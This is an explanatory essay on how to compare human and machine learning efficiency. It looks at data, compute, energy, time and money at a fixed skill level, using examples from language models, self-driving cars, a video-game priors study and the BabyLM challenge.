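# Units for comparing human and machine learning efficiency

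## What it means to compare learning efficiency

Learning efficiency is how little of a resource a learner uses to reach a given level of skill. A student who masters long division after twenty problems is more efficient in terms of problems than one who needs two hundred, regardless of the hours or tutoring fees each required. People compare humans and AI in the same way, often without saying which resource they mean, and cite the comparison as evidence of how far AI methods fall short of the brain or how soon AI could do human work cheaply.

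Some recent statements look contradictory for this reason. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, set the roughly 200 million words a person meets before adulthood against the tens to hundreds of trillions that go into a leading AI model, and called the gap close to a million-fold. One of the leaders of Google's Gemini project had a much smaller number: human learning is "a thousand times better", because a model must see a thousand times as much data to reach roughly similar capabilities. (An edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, gives the line to Noam Shazeer. Its speaker labels are shaky, since it credits the same joke about twins to two different people, and other accounts name Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.)

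In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that a fair comparison leaves out training and compares the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He thinks AI has "probably" caught up on that measure. But Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, hold that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI.

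The two statements about energy are compatible because Toyoizumi and colleagues count the energy used for learning and adaptation over a lifetime, while Altman leaves learning out. The two statements about data both count language, but their totals differ. The Google speaker gives a billion words for a person over a lifetime and "trillions" for a model. Patel counts a person's language only up to adulthood and gives a range for machines from ten trillion to hundreds of trillions. At the low end of that range, the gap is 50,000-fold.

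### How a language model learns, and how people then use it

Altman's argument depends on a line between training and use, which is sharp for machines and blurred for people.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Engineers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words averaging about four characters in English. At every position in the text, the network produces a probability for each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Many trillions of these predictions make up pretraining, the first and broadest stage. In later stages, the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct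 answers. Patel points out that a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem.

After that, engineers normally freeze the parameters, so running the model to get answers, which is called inference, doesn't change them. The model can still adapt to its input. Given a single example of an unfamiliar notation, it will often use the notation correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the adaptation is lost once the input is gone. People can't freeze their learning in this way. Someone who answers questions for a living also learns on the job, using the same brain and the same food for both.

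Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

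The number of parameters describes how big a network is, much as the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells, to which people loosely compare parameters) describes a brain. It is a poor guide to how much computation the network needs or how fast it runs. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters at every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but does badly by FLOP. The Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters but sends each token through only a small part of them, so it looks inefficient by parameter count but does very well by FLOP and speed. Reporting only one of these measures can therefore make either design look like the efficient one.

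### One ratio for each resource and each level

Write *r* for the resource and *C* for the capability level, meaning the test score or performance that both learners must reach before anyone compares their spending. Let $S_r(C)$ be the amount of *r* that a learner spends from its starting point until it first reaches *C*. The human-to-machine comparison is then

$$R_r(C) = \frac{S_r^{\text{machine}}(C)}{S_r^{\text{human}}(C)}$$

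A value above 1 means the person learned more efficiently in that resource, and a value below 1 means the machine did. In the Google remark, $R_{\text{data}}$ is about 1,000 at a level described as "roughly similar capabilities". Patel gives an $R_{\text{data}}$ of nearly a million but doesn't specify a level. Toyoizumi and colleagues put $R_{\text{energy}}$ well above 1. Altman's comparison doesn't fit the formula because it compares the resources used for answering rather than for learning.

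Researchers who compare machines with other machines already fix a level of performance and compare the resources needed to reach it. *Towards Computational Microscope of Chemical Order-Disorder via ML-Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation* (2026), a materials-science paper, defines data efficiency as the amount of data a model needs to reach a target accuracy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares training compute. It sorts language models into groups of similar estimated capability, takes the earliest model in each group with publicly known training compute, and looks for later models that reached the same group with less. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold per year, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because so few models qualify. Since estimates vary this widely even between machines on a common scale of skill, a ratio between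 a machine and a person is unlikely to be more precise.

The performance level at which learners are compared matters as much as the resource being measured. Dehghani and colleagues show learning curves for an image-recognition network under two training schedules. The short schedule reaches a respectable accuracy much sooner but then flattens out, while the long one ends up clearly better. The short schedule is therefore more efficient for a low target, but it never reaches a target near the long schedule's final accuracy, so the resources it would need have no finite value. They warn that reaching quality X twice as fast implies nothing about quality slightly above X. They also reject claims of the form "almost as good at a fraction of the cost", since the method that uses more resources may never have been tuned to use fewer. The same objection applies to "roughly similar capabilities",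 especially as the Google speaker adds that the models are perhaps slightly better in some areas and worse in others.

Could a shortfall in level be made good by quantity? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks not, at least for research. Standard growth models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. (Tadepalli's own "efficiency" is research output per unit of inference compute on tasks that AI can already do. That is a useful quantity, but it concerns work and not learning.)

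$R_r(C)$ also depends on where counting starts. A pretrained model and an untrained one are different learners for this purpose, as are an adult and a newborn. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data than networks need in pretraining, but that networks look about as data-efficient as people in narrow like-for-like tests, including tests of in-context learning.

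### The five resources

| Resource | Units | What the machine spends | What the person spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | words, tokens, bits or actions | text, images and practice attempts used in training | words heard and read, sensory input, moves tried |
| Training compute | FLOP | arithmetic over the whole of training | an estimate of equivalent work in the brain |
| Energy | joules or kilowatt-hours | electricity | energy from food |
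| Time | hours | time on the clock from start to finish | hours of practice, or years of life |
| Money | dollars | chips, power, data and staff | teaching, upkeep and forgone earnings |

The unit for data depends on the kind of experience: words or tokens for language, bits for sight and hearing, and actions for games, where players learn by trying moves. Any FLOP figure in the table's human entry for compute is an estimated equivalent, because the brain isn't known to do floating-point arithmetic. For energy, one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

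The same training run can be very large in one unit and modest in another. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played about 13,300 years' worth of games against itself. This took 44 days because many games ran in parallel, so experience and clock time differ by a factor of about 110,000 for the same learner at the same level. The essay also compares AlphaStar with a person who becomes competitive in well under a year of play. However, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, which is a higher bar than "competitive", so this comparison doesn't give a value of *R*.

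### Rates and totals

Comparing learning efficiency requires totals, but many commonly cited figures are rates. A watt, for example, is one joule per second. FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations a computer performs each second, while FLOP is the total number of operations.

Suppose a person, whose brain runs on 20 watts, takes an hour to learn to tell two species of bird apart. A computer that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s learns to do it equally well in one minute. The brain uses 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 joules. The computer uses 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 joules and performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The computer draws fifty times as much power as the brain but uses less energy. If it needed two minutes, it would use 120,000 joules, more than the brain, at the same power.

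Learning efficiency therefore can't be compared in watts alone. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a human cortex running on about 20 watts outperforms AI hardware using several hundred to several thousand watts at the same kind of pattern recognition. This may well be right about power, but comparing energy also requires knowing how long each side takes, and comparing learning requires a task in which both sides learn the patterns rather than just recognise them.

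Totals and rates are easier to confuse with compute, because writers use "FLOPs" to mean both floating-point operations and floating-point operations per second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's guidelines (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025). The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes the measure as a cumulative number of operations "per second", but it cannot be both a total and a rate. The computer in the bird example would take about 317 years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would take under twelve days, but the total, and therefore the legal position, would be the same.

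### Why the ratios do not merge into one score

Tokens and joules cannot be added because they are different units. Machine-to-human ratios have no units, so they can be averaged, but any average depends on a decision about how much each resource matters. Suppose a machine learns a skill from 10,000 examples in one hour, and a person learns it from 100 examples in ten hours. Then $R_{\text{data}}$ is 100 and $R_{\text{time}}$ is 0.1. Their geometric mean is about 3.2, which seems to favour the person, but only because the calculation gives a tenfold saving in examples the same weight as a tenfold saving in hours.

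Prices make the decision explicit. If $p_r$ is the price of one unit of resource *r*, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_r p_r\, S_r^{\text{machine}}(C)}{\sum_r p_r\, S_r^{\text{human}}(C)}$$

Suppose a machine learns a task from 10,000 examples in one hour, a person learns it from 100 examples in ten hours, and an hour costs 20 dollars for either learner. If an example costs one cent, the machine's total cost is 120 dollars and the person's is 201 dollars. If an example costs one dollar, the machine's is 10,020 dollars and the person's is 300 dollars. Which learner costs less therefore depends on the price of an example.

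Real prices differ at least this much between fields. In the materials-science paper, the training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations that often cost far more than training the model, so data is usually the scarce resource. For language models, text has been abundant. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that developers have therefore had little reason to learn more from each example. Although going over the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much fresh text, the essay says fresh text has usually been more economical. If so, a large $R_{\text{data}}$ partly reflects how cheap text was. According to the same essay, reducing data use further will probably require more and more compute, in which case $R_{\text{data}}$ would fall as the ratio for compute rose.

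The right weights also depend on what the learning is for. Patel argues that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still benefit overall, because they spread the cost over billions of later sessions, while a person's schooling serves only that person. But someone asking how close current methods are to the brain's has no reason to consider those sessions, and would give data or energy far more weight.

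Money puts different resources in a common unit, but it makes the comparison depend on prices. A ratio in dollars can change because electricity has become cheaper, even if neither humans nor machines learn any differently. A score that adds dollars to FLOP and joules also counts chips and electricity twice, because the training bill already includes them.

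## Choosing the skill, the level and the starting point

Before counting words or joules, anyone comparing two learners has to decide which skill they are acquiring, what score counts as having it, and what each learner already has when the count begins. These choices are central to the definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet starts by arguing that skill alone proves little about intelligence, because developers who know the test in advance can get a high score by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it unlimited training data.

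Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew beforehand), its experience, and how far the test departs from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Each task has a "sufficient skill threshold", the score at which a system has solved it, which Chollet acknowledges is subjective. This threshold serves the same purpose as the capability level $C$.

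The gap between practice and test has its own formula. Let $H(x)$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces $x$, and $H(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that produces $x$ with $y$ as its input. If $P$ is the simplest solution that does perfectly in practice, and $Q$ is the simplest that reaches the threshold on the test, then

$$\text{generalisation difficulty} = \frac{H(Q \mid P)}{H(Q)}$$

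A value near 0 means that what worked during practice also works on the test, and a value near 1 means practice hardly helps. A driving test on the street where the lessons took place has a value near 0, while a test on ice after summer lessons has a higher value. No general method can compute these lengths exactly, but researchers can at least report how closely the test resembled the practice. This is often hard to find out for language models, because the training text may contain the exam questions or near copies of them.

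Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition. One speaker in the critical dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is just efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. We can compare the resources that humans and machines use to learn a skill without settling that dispute, as long as we state the threshold and the priors.

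### A named test in place of "similar capability"

The best language models know more facts and more languages than any person, but they can lack skills that most adults pick up easily. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI models to do complex, open-ended jobs with robots. The person would never reach the model's score on a broad enough quiz, and the model hasn't reached the person's score on the robot task. In both cases one learner has no finite $S_r(C)$, so the comparison needs a particular test and a pass mark that both can reach.

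Even then, the ratio depends on how many skills are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads 10 trillion words and can then pass professional exams in fifty fields. A person reads 200 million words, passes in one field, and would need another 20 million for each further field. For a single exam, $R_{\text{data}}$ is 50,000. For all fifty, the person would need 1.18 billion words, and the ratio falls to about 8,500. The figure of 50,000 is correct for one exam, but it counts all the model's training data against only one of the fifty fields it learned.

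Even in driving, where both learners do the same thing on the same roads, the comparison depends on the level of skill chosen. A teenager who has just passed a driving test isn't yet a good driver. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The average person never reaches that level. Waymo's software presumably reached the level of an ordinary driving test long ago, with a fraction of the experience it has now.

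Tesla's level is harder to determine because its software scores well above the human level on one measure and well below it on another. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system drives the car while a person stays ready to take over. The company reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make it eight times safer. However, the electric-car news site Electrek notes that Tesla counts crashes differently from the federal data it uses for comparison. The supervised figure also reflects the software and the driver together, so it is a doubtful measure of the software alone. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, about four times the human rate in similar conditions.

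Researchers also can't measure a crash rate on a single learner. A learner who drives for twenty hours at 30 miles per hour covers 600 miles, less than a thousandth of the distance an average driver covers per major collision. Defining the level by crash rate means following thousands of new drivers, whereas a driving test gives a result for each of them in under an hour.

### Twenty hours of lessons or sixteen years of life

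Patel puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours, and 30 is another common figure. The difference hardly matters next to the distances self-driving cars have covered. Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026, according to Alphabet's chief executive in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). The lower figure still in circulation, "more than 200 million", comes from Waymo's August post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The August total would have been about 265 million at the pace of 50 million miles a quarter given in the headline of El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

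Tesla's supervised fleet has driven much farther, passing 14 billion miles on 27 August 2026, according to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor. The company's robotaxis have only just passed 10 million miles, and Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether that total includes supervised driving.

Adding a teenager's earlier life to the comparison requires measuring both sides in hours. Sixteen years at 14 waking hours a day comes to about 80,000 hours. The table converts miles to hours at an assumed average of 30 miles per hour.

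| Machine experience | Miles | Hours | Ratio to 20 hours of lessons | Ratio to 80,000 hours of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis | 10 million | 330,000 | 17,000 | 4 |
| Waymo, autonomous | 300 million | 10 million | 500,000 | 125 |
| Tesla, supervised | 14 billion | 470 million | 23 million | 5,800 |

Moving the starting point from the first lesson to birth shrinks every ratio by a factor of 4,000. Patel allows for this and still claims a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude between the teenager's experience and the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. Tesla's supervised miles support the claim, with a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude, but Waymo's road miles give a gap of only about two. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Including ten billion of those would raise its ratio to about 4,300, so the claim holds for Waymo only if simulation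 counts as experience.

However, none of these mileages is $S_r(C)$, which includes experience only up to the point where the learner first reaches $C$. Most of Waymo's autonomous miles came after the company judged the software fit to drive alone. The count should instead include the earlier test driving and simulation. Tesla's supervised miles are closer to this quantity, but the company didn't necessarily train on every mile its customers drove. Fleet totals are popular because companies announce them, but they could overstate or understate the data needed to learn to drive by a large factor.

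Another reply is that the gap is real but may partly reflect the car's limited memory rather than a poor way of learning. The network that steers has to run on a computer inside the vehicle, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same accuracy. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, over 3,000 times as many, if one synapse counts as one parameter.

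Patel has an argument against explanations of this kind, though it is aimed at language models. In the usual scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and its data, the two contribute separately:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Making the network infinitely large would remove only the middle term. Patel calculates that, for a model whose size and data are best balanced for its training compute, this would reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten, which is far smaller than the gap between models and people.

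The limit of ten depends on that balance, and a network small enough to run in a car may be far from it. If the size term is $k$ times the data term, an infinitely large network could reach the same error with $(1+k)^{1/\beta}$ times less data. Patel uses the value of $\beta$ fitted for the Chinchilla language models, 0.28. At that value, a balanced model has a $k$ of about 0.8, so an infinitely large network would need between eight and nine times less data. If a network were so small that $k$ was 9, the factor would be about 3,700. Constants fitted to text may not carry over to driving, and neither company publishes enough to calculate $k$ for its own network. Still, Patel's argument doesn't rule out the small-network reply for cars, even if it does for the largest language models.

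A more direct test would train a machine on about as much broad experience as a teenager has had, with no special emphasis on driving, and then give it 20 hours of driving practice. Fleet mileage can't replace that test because Waymo and Tesla train their systems for driving from the start.

### What prior knowledge is worth in a video game

Counting all 80,000 hours of a teenager's life as preparation for driving includes irrelevant experience, such as a year of piano practice. It would be better to know how much learning time the relevant knowledge saves. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured this for a simple computer game by changing it so that players could not use their prior knowledge.

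In their game, a small figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The players got no instructions or score, and the game just ended when they succeeded. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways but kept its layout, rules and shortest route to the door. They recruited a different group of 120 people online for each version and gave them up to 30 minutes.

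| Version | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Textured space, with every platform and ladder a different colour | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
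| Cues to objects, their meaning, their use and their similarity all hidden | 20 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. Players had used the pictures to plan their routes. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when the pictures were replaced with plain blocks. When the researchers hid all the visual cues at once, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and wandered almost at random.

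To test whether the redrawn games were harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was beyond the programs of the time. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or which surfaces the figure could use made no significant difference to the program. This suggests that people were slower in those versions more because they couldn't use what they already knew than because of visual clutter. The exception was the version where similar things looked different, in which the program needed nearly twice as many actions.

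We can also estimate $R_{\text{data}}$ in actions for the small game, since both learners finished it. People needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, a ratio of roughly 1,300. In a version redrawn to hide what things were and what they were for, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. Hiding all the cues in the full game slowed people down elevenfold, and a similar slowdown in the small game would bring the ratio to about 120. On that extrapolation, the visual cues account for about one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the program.

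It is hard to say what the other two consist of. Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left, and that games have goals. Some of the remaining gap must come from such knowledge and some may come from a better way of learning, but the experiment can't separate them. The program was also a 2018 design, and later ones need far less practice. The typical person might have needed longer than the 20-minute average, because many people gave up on the hardest version even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing.

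Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. Dubey and colleagues built a tiny game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and collected about a quarter of the reward that a program moving at random collected. A comparison on that game would make people look like the worse learners.

### Whether evolution was the brain's pretraining

Some of what the players knew predates their birth. If evolution supplied it, perhaps the count should start before then. On this view, evolution pretrained the brain over billions of years, so it is unfair to compare a child's few hundred million words with everything that an untrained network reads.

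Patel objects that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while leading AI models take up terabytes. The 3-gigabyte figure allows one byte for each of the genome's roughly 3 billion letters, but there are only four possible letters, so two bits each are enough and the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes. Counting only the protein-coding share would be too strict, because other stretches of DNA control where and when genes are active. Recording a single bit for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the genome's 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have passed down a trained network the way a developer copies a file of parameters.

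Evolution could have handed down something short and valuable. Patel thinks it probably found good hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, and good loss functions, the rules that score how badly the network is doing. The equivalent of parameter training would then take place during life. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were more important. In people, these would include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity.

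The game-playing program gives some idea of how much learning such short inheritances can save. Its designers used a type of network that treats the same pattern alike wherever it appears on the screen, which takes little code to specify. Dubey and colleagues suspect this is why the program needed nearly twice as many actions when the game was changed so that similar things looked different. The designers also gave the program a reward for curiosity. A standard learning method without one hadn't come close to finishing the small game after 10 million steps. Information of this kind would fit easily into a genome, so the storage objection has little force against inherited architecture or rewards, though it is strong against inherited parameters.

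Chollet's list of the knowledge humans probably inherit comes from developmental psychology. According to the theory of Core Knowledge, people are born with basic assumptions about objects (they hold together and don't vanish), agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and space. Other primates have much of the same knowledge. Chollet says evolution can pass on very little information, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for long enough, which rules out traffic lights and French spelling.

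Chollet separates inherited ways of learning, which are part of the intelligence under test, from inherited knowledge, which is a head start that a fair test must allow for. His solution is to use tasks that require only core knowledge, with no words, arrows or chess pieces, and to exclude systems that have more built-in knowledge than people do. That works for puzzles, but for driving or French, the practical choice is to start the person's count at birth and state that starting point.

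Adding evolution to the human total creates a worse problem, because the same billions of years would also belong in the machine's total. The engineers who designed the network and the people who wrote its training text also evolved. Adding the same enormous number to both totals pushes every ratio towards 1, regardless of how efficiently each learner learned.

### The cost of one more skill

Evolution explains, at most, why pretraining a model takes so many resources. Patel argues that it can't explain why the model still needs so many to learn the next skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but according to Patel, an AI model needs them even after pretraining.

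This claim is about marginal learning. We can extend the notation to cover it by letting $S_r(C \mid B)$ be the amount of resource $r$ that a learner with base $B$ uses to reach level $C$. If $B$ is empty, this is the total amount used to learn from scratch. If $B$ is an adult's education or a pretrained model's parameters, it is the marginal amount used to learn one more skill. Comparing 20 hours of driving lessons with everything that a car's software has ever trained on therefore compares one learner's marginal amount with another's total.

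Patel's evidence is the market for training data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who produce worked examples and marking schemes. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. If a pretrained model could learn these skills from one textbook, developers would have little reason to pay for this data.

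The spending suggests that marginal learning is expensive for machines, but we can't calculate a ratio from it. Developers keep buying examples as long as the extra quality pays, whereas $S_r(C \mid B)$ only covers learning up to the pass mark. Developers may also be aiming higher than a person who wants to be competent in a new programming language. And models need almost no new data for some skills, because in-context learning is enough.

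To get a usable figure, researchers could give a pretrained model 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of a skill, test it after each batch, and note when it first matches human performance. The skill has to be new to both the model and the people. Researchers can simply ask people whether a skill is new to them, but checking this for a model requires searching its training data, which most developers don't publish.

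## Counting language data in words and tokens

Comparing language data takes four steps. The first is to estimate how many words the person has heard and read by a stated age. The second is to convert the words to tokens, because developers measure training text in tokens. The third is to find out how much text the model trained on. The fourth is to decide whether text the model goes through several times counts once or every time, and to apply the same rule to the person. Patel skips two of these steps in estimating a near-million-fold gap, treating a word as one token and not addressing repetition.

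### Words heard and read by a stated age

The most direct evidence of how many words children hear comes from recorders that small children wear in a pocket. One study collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings from 329 families in the Denver area with children between two months and four years old. Software estimated that the children could hear an average of about 12,700 adult words a day, or 4.6 million a year. This includes speech the child overheard, but leaves out television, other children and people talking over each other. The amount hardly changed with age after the first five months. That is some reason to extrapolate it to older children, although they spend their days with teachers, friends and books.

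BabyLM, a yearly research competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, bases its word limit on these recordings. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates a child's input at 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million.

Among the 84 two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World*, the number of adult words a day ranged from 4,228 to 34,418. Because families differ so much, Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives bounds. The upper bound is about a million words of speech a month, or 60 million by age five. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for much of the time since childhood could have reached 400 million words. The lower bound is 100,000 words a month, or 6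 million by age five and, without any reading, about 30 million by age 20.

Patel assumes 2,000 words heard or read per hour, which gives 200 million by age 18 for someone awake about 15 hours a day. That rate is possible, since home recordings of young English-speaking children have averaged between 972 and 2,729 adult words an hour, but the Denver average was about 1,060. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) uses an older estimate of 350 million words by college age. The Google speaker's billion words over a lifetime is compatible with Frank's upper bound, because someone who hears a million words a month and reads another 10 million a year reaches a billion at about age 50. Most of the difference between these figures comes from the age and amount of reading they assume.

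These estimates all count the language people encounter, which may be more than they need. Frank points out that a child who hears far less talk than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Patel similarly argues that deaf people who sign and read are no less intelligent, though they take in far fewer than 200 million words. However, signs are language too, so a fair count would include them.

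### From words to tokens

Tokens include punctuation and parts of words, so a text has more tokens than words. The ratio depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits up the text. Houghton and colleagues give 150 million tokens for BabyLM's 100-million-word corpus, or 1.5 tokens per word. The training settings in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) imply about 1.6. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports 24 million words and about 47 million tokens in transcripts of conversations with young children, or nearly 2 tokens per word.

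For English, the conversion changes the ratio by at most a factor of two, but it can matter more in other languages. Charpentier and colleagues describe a Slovak version of BabyLM in which tokenisers built for English split sentences into so many pieces that they effectively shrank the data budget.

### The ratio for current models

Many companies keep the size of their training text secret, but published figures for recent large models run from about 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The table compares both ends of that range with figures for several people, assuming 1.5 tokens per word.

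| Person | Words | Tokens | Ratio at 15 trillion | Ratio at 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 9 million | 1.7 million | 4.4 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 90 million | 170,000 | 440,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old at BabyLM's ceiling | 100 million | 150 million | 100,000 | 270,000 |
| Eighteen-year-old at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 300 million | 50,000 | 130,000 |
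| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 600 million | 25,000 | 67,000 |

The largest ratio is nearly 180 times the smallest, mostly because of the choice of person. Going from the talkative home to the quiet one multiplies the ratio by ten, and going from the 20-year-old reader to the five-year-old in a talkative home multiplies it by almost seven. Going from 15 to 40 trillion tokens multiplies it by 2.7.

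Using an older model changes the ratio more. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) trained on about half a trillion tokens, only about 830 times what the 20-year-old reader has encountered. Frank compared people with GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which trained on over a trillion tokens, and so arrived at a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. A ratio without a named model is therefore hard to check and goes out of date quickly.

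Repetition can add another factor of ten or more. The human figures count exposures, because the recorder in a child's pocket picks up every word of a bedtime story each time a parent reads it. The matching figure for a model is the number of tokens it processed in training, including repeats. If a developer reports only the size of the dataset, that figure is too low for this comparison when the model trained on any of the data more than once.

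Like the mileages of self-driving fleets, these totals aren't tied to a level of skill, so none of the ratios is $R_{\text{data}}(C)$ yet.

### Models trained on a child's supply of words

BabyLM comes closer to fixing the level because it limits the training data and measures the resulting skill. Its two main tracks since 2023 have allowed up to 100 million and up to 10 million words of training text. Over half of the first corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles made up 31% of the corpus and speech to children only 5%. By 2025 the organisers had raised speech to children to 29 million of the 100 million words.

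One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Another test, GLUE, includes tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Small models performed no better than chance on GLUE when given only instructions or a few examples, so the teams trained them further on each task. The table shows the 2023 results for the overall winner, ELC-BERT, for the best of the organisers' baseline models, and for Meta's much larger Llama 2.

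| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (OPT-125M) | 10 million words | 63% | 62% |
| Baseline (OPT-125M) | 100 million words | 75% | 70% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 78% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% |

ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar with about a 13,000th of the text, and the best BLiMP score in the competition was only about 3% short of human performance. Llama 2 may have reached 84% early in its training on 2 trillion tokens and learned other things from the rest, so its $S_{\text{data}}$ for that score is unknown.

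Warstadt and colleagues also report that ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 on the combined score, 0.74 to 0.71. That score includes a third test, which measures whether a model follows a grammatical rule rather than a superficial cue when both fit its examples. Without that test, Llama 2 would have been slightly ahead.

The 2023 rules counted repeated text only once, because the organisers reasoned that people also replay some experiences in memory. But in 2024 they saw that models did better with more passes through the text, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) found that scores rose with training compute. So in 2025 the organisers capped total exposure at 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the others, equivalent to ten passes through a full corpus. Charpentier and colleagues argue that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child. The cap doesn't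 limit FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so a team can still use extra computation to get more out of each word.

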